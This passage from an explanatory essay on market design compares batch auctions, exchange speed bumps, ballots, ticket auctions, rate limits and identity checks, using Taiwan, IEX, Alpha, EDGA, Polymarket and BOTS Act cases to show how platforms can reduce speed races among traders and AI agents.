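Taiwan's switch from batch auctions to continuous trading apparently increased quoting traders' losses to faster or better-informed traders by 36%. *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) compared each of Taiwan's 100 largest companies with a similar one in South Korea and left out February to April, because the switch came as the pandemic was shaking markets everywhere. The spread that investors actually paid rose by only 5%, because the part that covers quoting traders' other costs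 and profits fell by 11%. Costs rose for the most heavily traded shares, while the two effects cancelled out for the less active ones.

According to Aldridge's survey, Lee, Riccò and Wang (2026) found that shares in small and medium-sized companies became easier to trade and more accurately priced after the switch to continuous trading, while price accuracy changed little for large companies. Faster traders took more of the gains, and individual investors lost more in the smaller companies' shares.

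The two studies are compatible, since they find different effects for different companies. Together, they are hard to reconcile with Du and Zhu's model, which suggests that slower trading suits small companies best. But the model measures whether shares reach the people who value them most, and easy trading and accurate prices may not guarantee that.

Citadel Securities' *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) also discusses Taiwan and warns that batching could hurt trading volumes and spreads. The firm has a stake in the question because it earns money by quoting prices in continuous markets. Volume did rise after Taiwan's switch, but Indriawan and colleagues think picking off probably caused much of the increase.

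None of this directly tests the tenth-of-a-second batches that might stop a speed race on an exchange. Taiwan's batches lasted 50 times as long, so its investors waited much longer for the same protection.

### European auctions that borrow their prices

Major exchanges have not replaced continuous trading with frequent batch auctions, as *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) notes. Several European markets run batch auctions alongside continuous trading, and the EU's markets regulator reviewed these auctions in 2019. Aldridge reports that 99.9% of the orders in them were tied to a price from another market. About 80% traded exactly halfway between the best buying and selling prices on a continuous exchange.

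Aldridge concludes that such auctions use prices without helping to discover them. That is a fair criticism of the European auctions, where traders can copy prices from a continuous market in the same shares and so have little reason to work out their own. But batch auctions can produce prices without a continuous market to copy from, as Taiwan's did for years.

### A model that ranks batching last

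In *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies*, Aldridge (2026) makes a more general case against batching. She models an ordinary exchange, a batch auction and a dark pool, which works like an exchange but hides orders until they trade, and compares the three. Traders in the model differ in how much they value a share and how much they lose by waiting.

The dark pool comes first in her ranking because traders who can see the order book waste time trying to improve their place in it. Batching comes last because everyone has to wait for the next auction, including people who would have paid the spread to trade at once, and because the risk that orders will go unfilled keeps away people with little to gain. In her main simulation, traders gained 17% more from the dark pool than from the exchange, and 52% more from the exchange than from batches. The ranking can fail when few traders arrive.

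A strong reply from supporters of batching is that the model includes the drawbacks of batching but omits its main benefit, lower spending on speed. Each trader in the model pays the same fixed cost to take part in any of the three markets, so batching can't reduce that spending.

They can also reply that the cost of waiting depends on how long each batch lasts. In a tenth-of-a-second batch, the average wait is 50 milliseconds. An investor who would pay £1 to save a minute loses less than a tenth of a penny by waiting that long. At the rate measured in London, the speed race costs an investor about 53 pence on a £10,000 trade. Aldridge's own analysis implies that shorter batches lose less.

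Aldridge also has a stake in the result. In a footnote to her survey, she discloses that she is affiliated with AbleBlox, a company developing a blockchain-based dark pool. That is a reason to check which costs the model includes, though it doesn't make the model wrong.

Her point about urgent traders still matters for other markets. On an exchange, someone in a hurry can pay the spread and trade immediately. Nobody can do that at a restaurant with a fixed menu and free reservations, so batching requests there doesn't take away an option people had. Aldridge cites work by Jacob Leshno on waiting lists, where people also can't pay to skip ahead. Leshno found that serving people in random order can work better than first come, first served, partly because fewer of them settle for something unsuitable to avoid a long wait.

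### A ballot for 40 tables

In the earlier example, 2,000 diners' agents sent 400,000 requests an hour for 40 tables. A restaurant could instead run a ballot:

1. Accept one entry per person from Monday noon to Tuesday noon.
2. Put all the entries in random order.
3. Offer tables to the first 40 and give them until the evening to confirm.
4. Keep the rest of the list, and offer any table that comes free to the next person on it.

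Each entry has a 2% chance of being among the first 40, whether it arrives in the first second or the last. Agents therefore gain nothing by entering faster, and a person without an agent has the same chance as everyone else. The time allowed for confirmation also helps agents that must wait for a user's approval.

The fourth step is easy to forget, but without it the agents would go back to checking for cancellations. If ten people cancel, 50 of the 2,000 get a table, so the chance rises to 2.5%, and checking every 18 seconds doesn't improve it.

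Ballots have their own problem when entering takes no money or effort. Suppose ten restaurants each have 40 tables on Saturday, and 2,000 diners each enter only their favourite restaurant's ballot. If the favourites are evenly spread, each ballot gets 200 entries and each diner has a 20% chance. If agents enter every diner in all ten ballots, each ballot gets 2,000 entries. A diner then has about an 18% chance of winning at least one table, but the table is usually not at their favourite restaurant. About 1.6% of diners win two or more tables and have to give the extras back.

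The booking platform could avoid this by running one ballot for all ten restaurants. Each diner's agent would submit a ranked list, and the platform would go through the diners in random order, giving each their highest-ranked choice still available. A diner can't gain by submitting a false ranking, because the platform uses it only when their turn comes. People find such lists tedious to fill in, but an agent that has its user's preferences can do it easily.

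A simulation in Aldridge's survey suggests that asking agents about their preferences can help a lot. When shopping agents received products at random, about half got one that was worth less to them than the average product on offer. A method that matched products to the agents' stated priorities reduced that share to 16%. Letting agents choose in turn, as in the restaurant ballot, worked about as well overall.

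A ballot removes the reward for speed, but the prize is still worth winning. If a diner values a table at $50, an entry with a 2% chance of winning it is worth $1, so the ballot works only if people can't cheaply enter many times.

### Stopping resale without leaving seats empty

The prize is much larger when winners can resell. The Broadway show *Hamilton* sold 46 seats a night by lottery for $10 each, while its best seats cost $849. It did not allow lottery winners to resell their tickets (Bhave and Budish, 2017, *Primary-Market Auctions for Event Tickets*). If it had, the lottery would have attracted brokers.

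To enforce a ban on resale, an organiser has to check who turns up. For Miley Cyrus's 2009 tour, fans had to bring the credit card they had used to buy the ticket. The organiser also needs a way to reuse tickets, because people fall ill or change their plans. At the 2012 London Olympics, sponsors who couldn't attend at the last minute left large blocks of seats empty. An organiser can reduce the number of empty seats by refunding returned tickets and offering them to the next person on the ballot list. A small fee for late returns would discourage people from entering ballots for shows they don't expect to attend.

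### What happened when Ticketmaster held auctions

A seller willing to charge more can remove the prize altogether. In 2003 Ticketmaster began auctioning some of the best seats at concerts. Fans bid per ticket, the highest bidders got the best seats, and winners paid their bids.

Bhave and Budish obtained Ticketmaster's records for 576 concerts in 2007. They compared the auction prices with what tickets in the same row at the same concert later sold for on eBay. They also knew what each seat would have cost without the auction, because Ticketmaster sold similar seats at a fixed price.

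| | Average price from Ticketmaster | Average gap to the resale price |
|---|---|---|
| At face value | $145 | $136 |
| By auction | $274 | $6 |

The auctions therefore left a typical reseller almost no profit, and performers earned nearly twice as much from these seats. The most experienced 1% of bidders, who were probably brokers, still made about $19 a ticket. Some of that was presumably payment for their time and risk.

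Inexperienced bidders sometimes paid far too much, because winners paid what they bid. Bhave and Budish suggest charging everyone in a row the same price, set by the highest bid for the row behind. A fan who bids too high would then usually pay no more than their neighbours, as Dana did when she bought at $10.04.

The auctions died out anyway. Ticketmaster used them most between about 2005 and 2008, and in 2017 Bhave and Budish found none at large venues in five American cities. They suspect fans prefer the convenience of a fixed price and find ticket auctions distasteful. Many sellers have instead used resale data to set better fixed prices. In 2017 all 30 major-league baseball teams varied their prices by game, and on average the most expensive game cost 2.2 times as much as the cheapest.

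AI agents could make auctions more convenient, since a fan would only have to set a maximum price, but they wouldn't make a $274 ticket feel fairer.

### Queue, ballot or auction

The table adds an auction to the earlier comparison of resellers and luck, in which 100 tickets are sold at $50. Of the 300 fans, 100 would pay up to $150 and the rest up to $80. In the queue, resellers' bots buy every ticket, and the resellers charge $120. The auction price could be anywhere between $80 and $150, so the table uses $120 for the auction too.

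| | Queue | Ballot without resale | Auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets in | Fans who will pay $120 | A random third of the fans | Fans who will pay $120 |
| Promoter's revenue | $5,000 | $5,000 | $12,000 |
| Value left for fans | $3,000 | $5,333 | $3,000 |
| Spent on software and accounts | $6,800 | Little | Little |
| Total value after that spending | $8,200 | $10,333 | $15,000 |

The queue is the worst choice here. Fans do no better than in the auction, and most of the extra money is spent on the race to be first instead of going to the promoter. A queue would still be fine for a show that doesn't sell out.

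The auction creates the most value if willingness to pay is a good measure of how much people want to go. But fans as a group do better in the ballot, and only the ballot gives those who can't afford $120 a chance of getting a ticket. *Market design and live events* (2023), the American Economic Association's summary of an interview with Budish, likewise cautions that consumers are unlikely to feel the benefits of ticket auctions.

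A promoter can also combine the two, much as *Hamilton* combined cheap lottery seats with expensive ones. Suppose it auctions 50 tickets and then holds a ballot for the other 50 at their face value of $50. Fans who value a ticket at $150 would bid only about $130, because if they lose the auction, they still have a one-in-five chance of a $50 ticket. The promoter would take in about $9,000 instead of $5,000 and still sell half the seats at face value.

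### Batching offers to AI agents

Batching could also stop sellers from racing to reply first, which they might do if buyers' agents keep accepting the first offer. In the earlier fence example, replying first instead of last was worth $187 per enquiry. A marketplace could hold all the offers for five minutes and then deliver them together. The homeowner would hardly notice the delay, and a firm that replied in two seconds would have no advantage over one that took two minutes. The marketplace should also shuffle the offers, since some agents favour certain positions in a list.

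Someone with a burst pipe can't wait five minutes for a plumber, so the marketplace would need an option for urgent jobs. It would also have to discourage agents from using that option for ordinary jobs, perhaps by charging a small fee. Otherwise, agents would mark every job as urgent and the race would start again.

Batches are also pointless when requests rarely compete. If a hotel gets two requests a day for the same room, a five-minute batch will nearly always contain just one of them, and batching only makes that guest wait. A platform can use its logs to find the items that several buyers want at once, and batch requests only for those.

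## Delaying requests: speed bumps

A platform can also delay requests briefly and still serve them one at a time. Exchanges call this delay a speed bump. Its effect depends on which messages the exchange delays and whether the delay is always the same length.

### One piece of news under four rules

Suppose Ann is again offering 100 shares at $10.02 when a price change on another exchange makes them worth $10.10. A rival's buy order reaches Ann's exchange 200 microseconds after the change, and her message withdrawing the offer arrives at 300 microseconds. The table shows when the exchange acts on each message, in microseconds after the price change.

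| Rule | Rival's order | Ann's withdrawal | Who wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 200 | 300 | The rival |
| 350 for every message | 550 | 650 | The rival |
| 350 only for orders that would trade at once | 550 | 300 | Ann |
| Random, 1,000 to 3,000 for every message | 1,200 to 3,200 | 1,300 to 3,300 | The rival 55% of the time |

A uniform delay leaves the rival as far ahead as before, but a one-sided delay puts Ann ahead if she can react in time. If her message took 700 microseconds, the rival would still get the shares, and several rivals would still race one another for them. *Libra* points out that a fixed delay can't settle a race between two traders who both want to buy or who both want to post a quote.

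With a random delay, each message has its own waiting time. If the rival is ahead by d and the waiting times are spread evenly over a range W, Ann's message gets through first with probability (1 − d/W)²/2. Here d is 100 and W is 2,000, so she escapes 45% of the time. The rival gains little from a small lead, but Ann also gains little from trying to withdraw quickly.

### Why IEX delays everyone

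The American stock exchange IEX combines a uniform delay, which looks pointless in the table, with automatic repricing, which gives the delay its purpose. Rosenbaum (2026), writing for a federal appeals court in *Citadel Securities LLC v. U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission*, explains that every incoming order passes through 38 miles of coiled fibre-optic cable, which adds 350 microseconds. Price data from other exchanges bypasses the coil.

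Suppose Ann lets the exchange change her price for her, and the exchange's software receives the news after 250 microseconds. It can reprice her offer immediately, 300 microseconds before the rival's order comes out of the coil. Without the delay, the rival would have bought her shares 50 microseconds before the software received the news. News takes 185 to 341 microseconds to travel between the exchanges' data centres in New Jersey, so a 350-microsecond delay is just long enough.

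Ann doesn't get this help if she withdraws the offer herself, because her message also goes through the coil, or if the software fails to detect the news. The software uses a formula that checks other exchanges' quotes for signs of an imminent price change.

In an earlier case, IEX showed that 24% of its share trading took place in the 0.007% of the day when its software detected such a change, or about 1.6 seconds of a six-and-a-half-hour trading day. This concentration is hard to explain unless some traders were aiming for those moments.

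Traders on IEX also seem less hurried. *Modeling bid and ask price dynamics with an extended Hawkes process* (2022) found that they responded less strongly to recent activity there than on other exchanges, both when posting quotes and when trading against them. This may be because the delay makes speed less valuable, or because the most careful traders use hidden, automatically repriced orders, which don't appear in the data.

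*Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?* (2019) reports a laboratory experiment that separates the effect of the delay from that of repricing. People paid for faster technology and then raced to trade against a computer's quotes. A uniform delay didn't change how much they spent on speed, and a one-sided delay cut their spending by only about a fifth on average. Such a small cut is a reason not to expect a delay alone to end a speed race. Participants took seconds to react, which is closer to the pace of AI agents than to that of a stock exchange.

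### What happened around Canada's Alpha exchange

In September 2015, the Canadian stock exchange Alpha began imposing a random delay of one to three milliseconds on orders that would otherwise trade immediately. Fast traders who had posted quotes there could withdraw them during the delay. This protected them from having outdated quotes picked off, but it also let them avoid ordinary large orders.

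Suppose a fund wants 5,000 shares and five exchanges, including Alpha, each offer 1,000 at $10.02. The fund's broker sends each exchange an order for 1,000. Four of the orders trade immediately, but Alpha delays the fifth. Traders on Alpha see the four trades, guess that a large buyer is active and withdraw their offers before the delay ends. If the fund then has to pay $10.04 for the last 1,000 shares, the delay has cost it $20. Traders call this withdrawal of offers quote fading.

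*The Value of a Millisecond* (Chen, Foley and colleagues, 2017) found that fast traders who posted quotes on Alpha earned more after the change, at the expense of those who posted quotes elsewhere and of the market as a whole. Traders on the other exchanges received more of the orders that Alpha's traders avoided. The harm was greatest in shares whose prices tended to move against a quote immediately after someone traded with it. An earlier version of the paper reported that costs rose across the market for investors who traded against quotes.

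The SEC later considered this evidence when an American exchange proposed a similar delay. In a letter summarised in the SEC's *Order Disapproving Proposed Rule Change* (2020), Citadel Securities wrote that Chen and colleagues had found that quote fading rose by 46% on average. Citadel also estimated that traders cancelled 70% to 80% of the volume offered on Alpha before it could trade, compared with about 30% on exchanges with similar fees. The exchange seeking approval called that analysis fundamentally flawed.

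Canadian regulators, however, found no evidence in their own study that the change had hurt market-wide quality. Critics replied that the same study showed higher costs for some institutional investors. Alpha changed its fees at the same time, charging people who posted quotes and giving a rebate to people who traded against them, so it is difficult to say how much of any effect came from the delay. The gain to Alpha's fast traders seems better established than the size of the loss elsewhere.

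### Less reward for finding things out

Quote fading can also make research unprofitable. Suppose an analyst spends $200 to discover that a share everyone else values at $10.00 is worth $10.10. If five exchanges each offer 1,000 shares at $10.02, buying them all earns $400, or $200 after the cost of the research. If the first purchase prompts traders on the other four exchanges to withdraw their offers, the analyst earns only $80 and loses $120 overall.

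Baldauf and Mollner (2020), in *High-Frequency Trading and Market Performance*, model what happens when quoting firms react faster. Traders who do research have less time to act on it, so they do less research. But spreads narrow, because quoting firms lose less to better-informed traders. A market therefore faces a tradeoff between narrower spreads and better-informed prices.

In their model, it is still better to delay every message except withdrawals. Picking off makes the trade-off worse than it has to be, and this kind of delay removes that loss, as frequent batch auctions do, but not the trade-off itself. The same economists wrote to the SEC that investors would probably share in the benefits of a one-sided delay.

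### The four milliseconds that the SEC refused

Cboe's EDGA exchange sought approval to impose a delay of up to four milliseconds on orders that would otherwise trade immediately. It based that figure on the distance between Chicago and New Jersey. News from the Chicago futures market takes 4,005 microseconds to reach New Jersey by microwave and about 7,750 by ordinary fibre. Under the plan, an order from a firm using microwave would arrive after 4,005 microseconds and wait until 8,005. A firm using fibre could therefore withdraw its quote about 255 microseconds before that order could trade.

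The SEC refused in February 2020, for several reasons:

- EDGA hadn't shown how much of its trading involved such races. Its data covered six securities, and it didn't explain why it had chosen them.
- The delay would cover every share, including those with no related contract in Chicago, and would hold ordinary investors' orders along with those of the fastest firms.
- Quoting firms could use the four milliseconds to watch trades on other New Jersey exchanges and then withdraw.
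- Anyone who needed more than four milliseconds to withdraw would still lose money to faster traders. EDGA offered no evidence that affordable software would solve this.
- The firms that gained protection would take on no duty in return, such as posting larger quotes.

The ruling was that EDGA had failed to make its case, not that the delay would hurt investors. Supporters answered the third point by saying that a broker could send its order to EDGA four milliseconds before its other orders, so that they would all trade at the same time. Opponents replied that the market might move while the broker waited. A random delay like Alpha's makes this timing even harder, because the broker can't know when the exchange will release the order.

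### Why IEX won in 2026

The SEC approved IEX's delay for shares in 2016. In September 2025 it approved a version for options, which are contracts to buy or sell a share at a set price by a set date. Citadel Securities challenged that decision and lost in May 2026. OCC (2026), which guarantees and settles options trades, reports that IEX's options exchange opened on 2 October.

Citadel mainly objected that the protection is one-sided in effect. The software acts when a price change would hurt the firm that posted the quote, but not when the change would help it. Rosenbaum accepted that this treats traders differently but found the SEC's reasons for allowing it sound. The software follows a published formula, so a firm can't choose to back out of a particular trade. The protection is also available only to firms that have promised to keep quoting, and such a firm may have to update thousands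 of option prices when one stock's price moves.

Repricing would also be rare. IEX estimated that it would affect quotes for less than 0.001% of the trading day on average, or under a quarter of a second. For some options the figure could reach 0.2%, about 47 seconds. Citadel argued that the relevant measure is the number of orders that arrive in those moments, not the length of time. This was a reasonable point, but the court rejected it because the orders most likely to arrive then are the ones the rule is meant to stop.

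The main difference from EDGA is that only the exchange's formula can use the extra time on IEX, whereas any firm fast enough could have used it on EDGA for any reason. But the court asked only whether the SEC had acted reasonably, and much of the evidence about options came from trading firms that stood to benefit. IEX's new exchange should provide better evidence once it has been open longer.

Citadel also complained that brokers can't avoid the delay, because they must send orders to IEX whenever it shows the best price. That could change for shares. Law360's *SEC Proposes Rescinding Trade-Through Rule* reports a June 2026 proposal to end the rule that stops exchanges from trading at worse prices than those displayed elsewhere. Options have a separate rule.

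### Delays and fees in prediction markets

On the prediction market Polymarket, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if, for example, bitcoin rises in the next five minutes. Dune, a blockchain-data company, found that automated accounts did more than half of the trading by value in Polymarket's 5- and 15-minute markets. A contract's price can lag behind bitcoin's, so these accounts can trade against quotes that others haven't yet updated.

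Polymarket has tried both fees and delays. In January 2026 it began charging a fee to traders who accept existing quotes in its 15-minute crypto markets (Chepkova, 2026, *Polymarket Introduces Dynamic Fees to Curb Latency Arbitrage in Short-Term Crypto Markets*). If a quote is out of date by two cents and the fee is three cents, a trader who exploits it loses money no matter how fast they are, but ordinary buyers pay the fee too.

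A report on the site of the crypto exchange MEXC describes how traders discovered that an earlier half-second delay had disappeared without an announcement. Polymarket's *Order Lifecycle* now lists a 250-millisecond delay for orders that would trade immediately in some crypto and finance markets, and a separate delay for live sports.

Since 5 June 2026, traders have been unable to cancel an order during the 250-millisecond delay, according to *Polymarket Locks Taker Orders to Curb Automated Gaming* (2026). Without that rule, a bot could order contracts whenever bitcoin rose and cancel if the price fell back before the delay ended. It would see another quarter of a second of price moves before committing, and keep only the good trades. EDGA's plan ruled out the same tactic by processing such cancellations only after releasing the order.

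The cryptocurrency exchange Kraken also delays only orders that would trade immediately. Kraken's *Maker Protection* describes the delay as a way to give traders with standing quotes time to react. The exchange exempts its ten most traded contracts of the relevant type to avoid slowing active trading. These rule descriptions don't measure whether spreads narrowed.

### How nine copies beat a random delay

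If the exchange draws a new random delay for every message, a trader can send several copies and benefit from the one with the shortest delay. This doesn't work against a fixed delay.

Suppose each copy of a request is delayed by a random time, spread evenly between one and three milliseconds. On average, N copies divide that two-millisecond range into N + 1 equal gaps, so the fastest copy takes 1 + 2/(N + 1) milliseconds. That average is 2.0 milliseconds with one copy, 1.4 with four and 1.2 with nine.

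The effect on Ann is larger than those averages suggest. The rival is still 100 microseconds ahead of her:

| Copies the rival sends | Copies Ann sends | Chance that Ann withdraws in time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 45% |
| 9 | 1 | 6% |
| 9 | 9 | 31% |

If Ann copies her rival's tactic, she does better than if she sent one message but worse than when neither of them sent extra copies. With nine copies each, the shortest delay on both sides is close to the one-millisecond minimum, so the 100-microsecond lead matters more again. The exchange now handles 18 messages instead of two, and traders have a reason to pay for both speed and volume.

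The rival can send extra copies without buying too many shares, because once one copy has taken Ann's 100, the others can expire unfilled. The exchange could give all of a trader's messages about the same share the same delay, but someone with nine accounts would still get nine random delays. Charging for each request would also discourage copies.

### Protecting sellers whose prices are out of date

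For AI agents, the closest match to picking off was the hotel still offering $150 rooms after a band announced a concert. A booking site could hold each booking for 30 seconds so the hotel could update its price first. This would help a chain with pricing software but not an owner who checks prices once an hour. The SEC objected to EDGA's delay partly for this reason.

The site would do better to borrow IEX's approach by watching for announcements itself and repricing rooms with a formula that hotels agree to in advance. The delay would then need to last only as long as the site's software takes to detect an announcement, and small hotels would get the same protection as large ones.

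Either version could cause quote fading. Suppose an agent books ten rooms across five hotels for a family wedding. If the first booking leads the other four hotels to raise their prices while the remaining requests are delayed, the family pays more even though it had no inside information. The site could prevent this by honoring the price in effect when a request arrives, unless news from outside the site caused the price to change.

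### Making the buyer's agent wait

A marketplace that delivers offers in batches stops sellers from racing to exploit agents' habit of taking the first offer. Without such a marketplace, a buyer's agent can get the same result by waiting a fixed time before comparing offers. Some investors already accept such a wait. Cboe told the SEC that one Nasdaq order type has a built-in half-second delay.

The agent should wait for a set time rather than a set number of offers. If it stops after three offers and ten firms are competing, the firms will race to be among the first three.

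The wait has to be long enough that a competent seller rarely misses the deadline. In the fence example, with three firms and a $400 job, a place in the comparison is worth about $133 when all three reply in time. A firm that misses the deadline 1% of the time would gain only $1.33 per enquiry by becoming faster. If it missed half the time while its rivals never did, it would gain $67, which is enough to make firms compete on speed again. A sensible wait therefore covers about 99% of replies from the sellers the buyer wants to hear from. If those replies take up to 40 seconds, a minute is enough.

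Covering 99% of each firm's replies also matters because the chance of missing at least one reply grows with the number of firms. With ten firms, the agent would receive all their replies about 90% of the time. If each firm met the deadline only 95% of the time, that would fall to 60%.

The buyer loses time as a result. Suppose ten firms' prices are spread evenly between $100 and $200, and each firm is equally likely to answer at any moment in the next ten minutes. If no firm answers in time, the buyer can get the job done elsewhere for $200.

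| Wait | Average price | Price plus waiting, at $5 a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | $142 | $152 |
| 5 minutes | $118 | $143 |
| 8 minutes | $111 | $151 |
| 10 minutes | $109 | $159 |

A buyer who wants a fence next month loses nothing by waiting the full ten minutes. A buyer whose time is worth $5 a minute should stop waiting after about five minutes, even though slower firms will miss out. Delays therefore do less to reduce the speed race when the job is more urgent.

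Waiting fails when other buyers can take the item first. If a room has a 10% chance of being booked each minute, an agent that waits five minutes loses it 41% of the time. Its waiting then helps only the buyers who don't wait, so the platform has to hold everyone's requests and process them together in a batch or ballot.

A delay can also fail because of how sellers respond. A firm could make an offer that expires after 30 seconds, which forces the agent to decide early. If agents always ignored such offers, most sellers would have little reason to make them. But some sellers have a good reason to keep offers short. A fuel supplier that holds its price for ten minutes has to sell at the old price if the wholesale price jumps, so it will either refuse to hold it or charge more. For goods like these, the delay should be much shorter.

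Sellers shouldn't see one another's offers during the wait, or they may delay their own until the last seconds, as bidders do on eBay. Making the deadline random would discourage that but reward speed again. If the wait were equally likely to be any length from one to five minutes, a firm that replied after two minutes would miss the deadline a quarter of the time.

Finally, the agent has to follow the rule, and a language model told to wait might still pay as soon as a suitable offer appears. A safer design has ordinary software collect the offers and pass them to the model in random order when the time is up.

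## Limiting and charging for requests: rate limits, identity checks and fees

A random delay rewards traders who send extra copies of an order, and a ballot rewards diners who enter more than once. Both rules work better if the platform can limit how many requests each party sends or charge for extra ones.

### A bucket of tokens

A rate limit caps how many requests one account or user may send in a given time. Many websites enforce one with an algorithm called a token bucket. Each user has an imaginary bucket that holds up to B tokens and gains r tokens a minute until it is full. Every request uses one token, and the site refuses requests while the bucket is empty. A user can therefore get at most B + rt answers in t minutes.

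In the restaurant example, 2,000 diners each had an agent that checked for a table 200 times an hour. Suppose the booking site gives each agent a bucket of ten tokens that gains one token every five minutes. An agent that starts with a full bucket and checks every 18 seconds gets ten answers in under three minutes. After that, the site answers only about one check in 17. Over a day the agent gets at most 298 answers instead of 4,800. Once the buckets have run down, the site answers about 24,000 checks an hour instead of 400,000. The refused checks still arrive, but refusing one takes much less computing than looking for a free table.

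The cap also helps people without agents. While awake, a person who checks every five minutes now has the same chance as an agent of catching a cancellation.

Diners need some spare tokens because they may send several requests in a few seconds while comparing dates. But if the restaurant releases its tables at noon, 2,000 agents with ten tokens each can send 20,000 requests at once. Limiting each bucket to three tokens would cut that to 6,000, but could also delay these diners. An agent needs only one token to win a table if its request arrives first, so a rate limit reduces crowding, but agents still compete on speed.

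### Whose bucket?

The site also has to decide what gets a bucket.

| One bucket for each | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Account | One party can open many accounts |
| Device or network address | A household or office may share one, and so may thousands of users of an agent that runs on its maker's servers |
| Person | The site has to find out who everyone is |
| Agent provider | The provider decides which of its users to serve |

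The last option is attractive because there are few providers, and a platform can identify and bill those that use an approved route, such as Resy's booking service inside ChatGPT. *What websites blocking AI agents means for your work* (Owen, 2026) summarises a report in The Verge that Yelp admits only agents whose companies pay for its data licence.

Giving every provider the same cap would be unfair to users of the larger ones, though. Suppose 1,500 of the diners use one company's agent and 500 use another's, and the site allows each company 6,000 checks an hour. Each of the first company's users gets four checks an hour, while each of the second's gets twelve. A cap proportional to the number of users would fix this, but would give companies a reason to overstate that number.

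An agent company under a tight cap could save requests by checking once for all its users. One check every 18 seconds could serve all 1,500 users, cutting the company's requests from 300,000 an hour to 200. That would solve the restaurant's traffic problem, but when a table came free, the agent company would decide which user got it, and it might choose whoever paid for the premium plan.

### Fifty entries in one ballot

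Now suppose the restaurant runs a ballot for its 40 tables, and one of the 2,000 diners enters 50 times under different names. There are then 2,049 entries. The chance that none of the 50 comes among the first 40 is

(1999/2049) × (1998/2048) × … × (1960/2010)

which is about 37%. The diner therefore gets a table about 63% of the time, while somebody with a single entry has a chance of about 2%. If all 2,000 diners copied the trick, everyone's chance would go back to about 2% and the site would have 100,000 entries to process. Computer scientists call the use of duplicate identities to get around per-person rules a Sybil attack.

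An entry fee high enough to deter a reseller would deter ordinary diners first, because an entry is worth less to them. An ordinary diner's entry is still worth only about $1. A reseller with 50 entries wins 0.98 tables on average, so at $100 a reservation each entry is worth about $1.95. With a lower fee, people could still buy extra chances by paying for more entries. The platform could charge only for a second entry, but it would need a way to tell that both entries came from the same person.

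Making accounts harder to open has a similar weakness, because people can reuse the same account. An account that costs $10 to set up adds only ten cents to the cost of each entry if its owner uses it in 100 ballots.

### What it costs to know who somebody is

Per-person limits therefore depend on identity checks. A platform can ask for an email address, a phone number, a payment card or a passport. Each is harder to duplicate than the one before, but also excludes more people, since some fans have no passport or no card in their own name. If a check wrongly rejects 3% of genuine applicants, it turns away 60 of the 2,000 diners. Only about one of them would have won a table, but the same people are likely to fail the check every time, whereas diners who lose a ballot have a new chance each week.

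Stronger identity checks also put more of people's privacy at risk. A booking site that keeps passport scans has a record of where and when named people eat, and a thief who copies those files can do them far more harm than missing a reservation would.

A ballot can avoid much of this by checking only the winners. The site draws the list, asks the first 40 people on it to prove who they are, and replaces anyone who can't. The other 98% of applicants never show a document. In the example, the diner's 49 invented names become useless because an invented person can't pass the check. Borrowed names are harder to stop, because fifty real friends can all pass. The restaurant would also have to check that the winner is the person who comes to dinner.

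Another possibility is a digital credential, which an organisation gives each person after checking them once. The person can then prove to a booking site that they haven't already entered, without revealing their name. This works only if each person can get just one credential. If each agent company issued its own, a diner with agents from three companies would have three entries. A single issuer would avoid this, but anyone it refused would be shut out of every ballot that relied on it.

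### How the BOTS Act has worked

Laws can also back up sellers' limits. The US Congress passed the Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act in 2016. Its central ban applies whether or not a bot is used. As the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) quotes it, nobody may "circumvent a security measure, access control system, or other technological control" that a ticket seller uses to enforce its posted limits or its rules about the order of purchase.

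The government hardly used the law at first. The FTC announced the first cases in January 2021, against three New York brokers that had allegedly used bots and hundreds of fake accounts to buy more than 150,000 tickets. The brokers in one 2021 complaint had already promised not to use ticket bots for New York events, according to the Justice Department. Sicurella (2026), in *Georgia firm faces FTC fine for reselling tickets to Megan Moroney, Metallica*, reports that the 2021 cases were the only ones before March 2025, when an executive order from President Trump called for rigorous enforcement.

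Three more cases against brokers have followed. The first was against Key Investment Group, whose 49 accounts at one Taylor Swift concert were part of a much larger operation. The Atlanta newspaper AJC (2025) reported that Key had allegedly spent nearly $57 million on tickets in 14 months, and Relix's *FTC Files BOTS Act Suit Against Key Investment Group* put its resale income at over $64 million. In July 2026 the FTC settled with Elite Events, a broker in Georgia. In October the Justice Department sued REPS & Company of San Diego, in by far the largest case, which Alston (2026), in *Broker Sued for Allegedly Buying 18.5 Million Concert Tickets for Resale Purposes*, describes. The figures are the government's allegations:

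| Broker | Tickets bought | At one concert | Gain from resale | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three New York brokers (2021) | Over 150,000 | | | Paid $3.7 million of a $31 million judgment |
| Key (2025) | 379,776 | 273 tickets, 49 accounts | About $7 million before other costs | Key disputes the claims |
| Elite (2026) | Over 100,000 | 277 tickets, 75 accounts | Over $3.5 million | Paid $300,000 of a $10.7 million judgment |
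| REPS (2026) | 18.5 million | 7,624 tickets, at least 1,300 accounts | Nearly $121 million | Government filed suit in October |

The penalties that brokers have paid look too small to deter anyone. A $10.7 million penalty would deter a broker that expected to make $3.5 million if the chance of having to pay were above one in three, but a $300,000 penalty wouldn't deter that broker even if it were certain. The courts suspended most of both judgments because the brokers couldn't pay. The ban on future conduct may matter more. It stops Elite's owners from using multiple accounts to get around limits and from paying for tickets in anyone else's name.

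Elite's case also shows why distinguishing people from software isn't enough. A test that only a person can pass would not have stopped any of the hundreds of human buyers the company allegedly recruited, many of them in countries such as Egypt and the Philippines. Its job advertisements offered $400 to $600 a week.

Key argues that Congress aimed the Act at malicious software, while Key's staff used ordinary web browsers. It also says that on the FTC's reading, anyone with a second account could be breaking federal law (Meadowlands Media prints the statement). The Act's wording seems to favour the FTC on the first point, since it covers getting around a control by any means. The second point is stronger, because a fan who borrows her husband's account to buy two extra tickets is doing on a small scale what Key allegedly did with thousands of accounts, and only the FTC's choice of targets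 protects her. Key also argued in its own lawsuit that Ticketmaster had implicitly allowed its practices (Relix, *FTC Targets Secondary Ticketing Industry for BOTS Act Violations*).

### Can a seller break the law that protects its limits?

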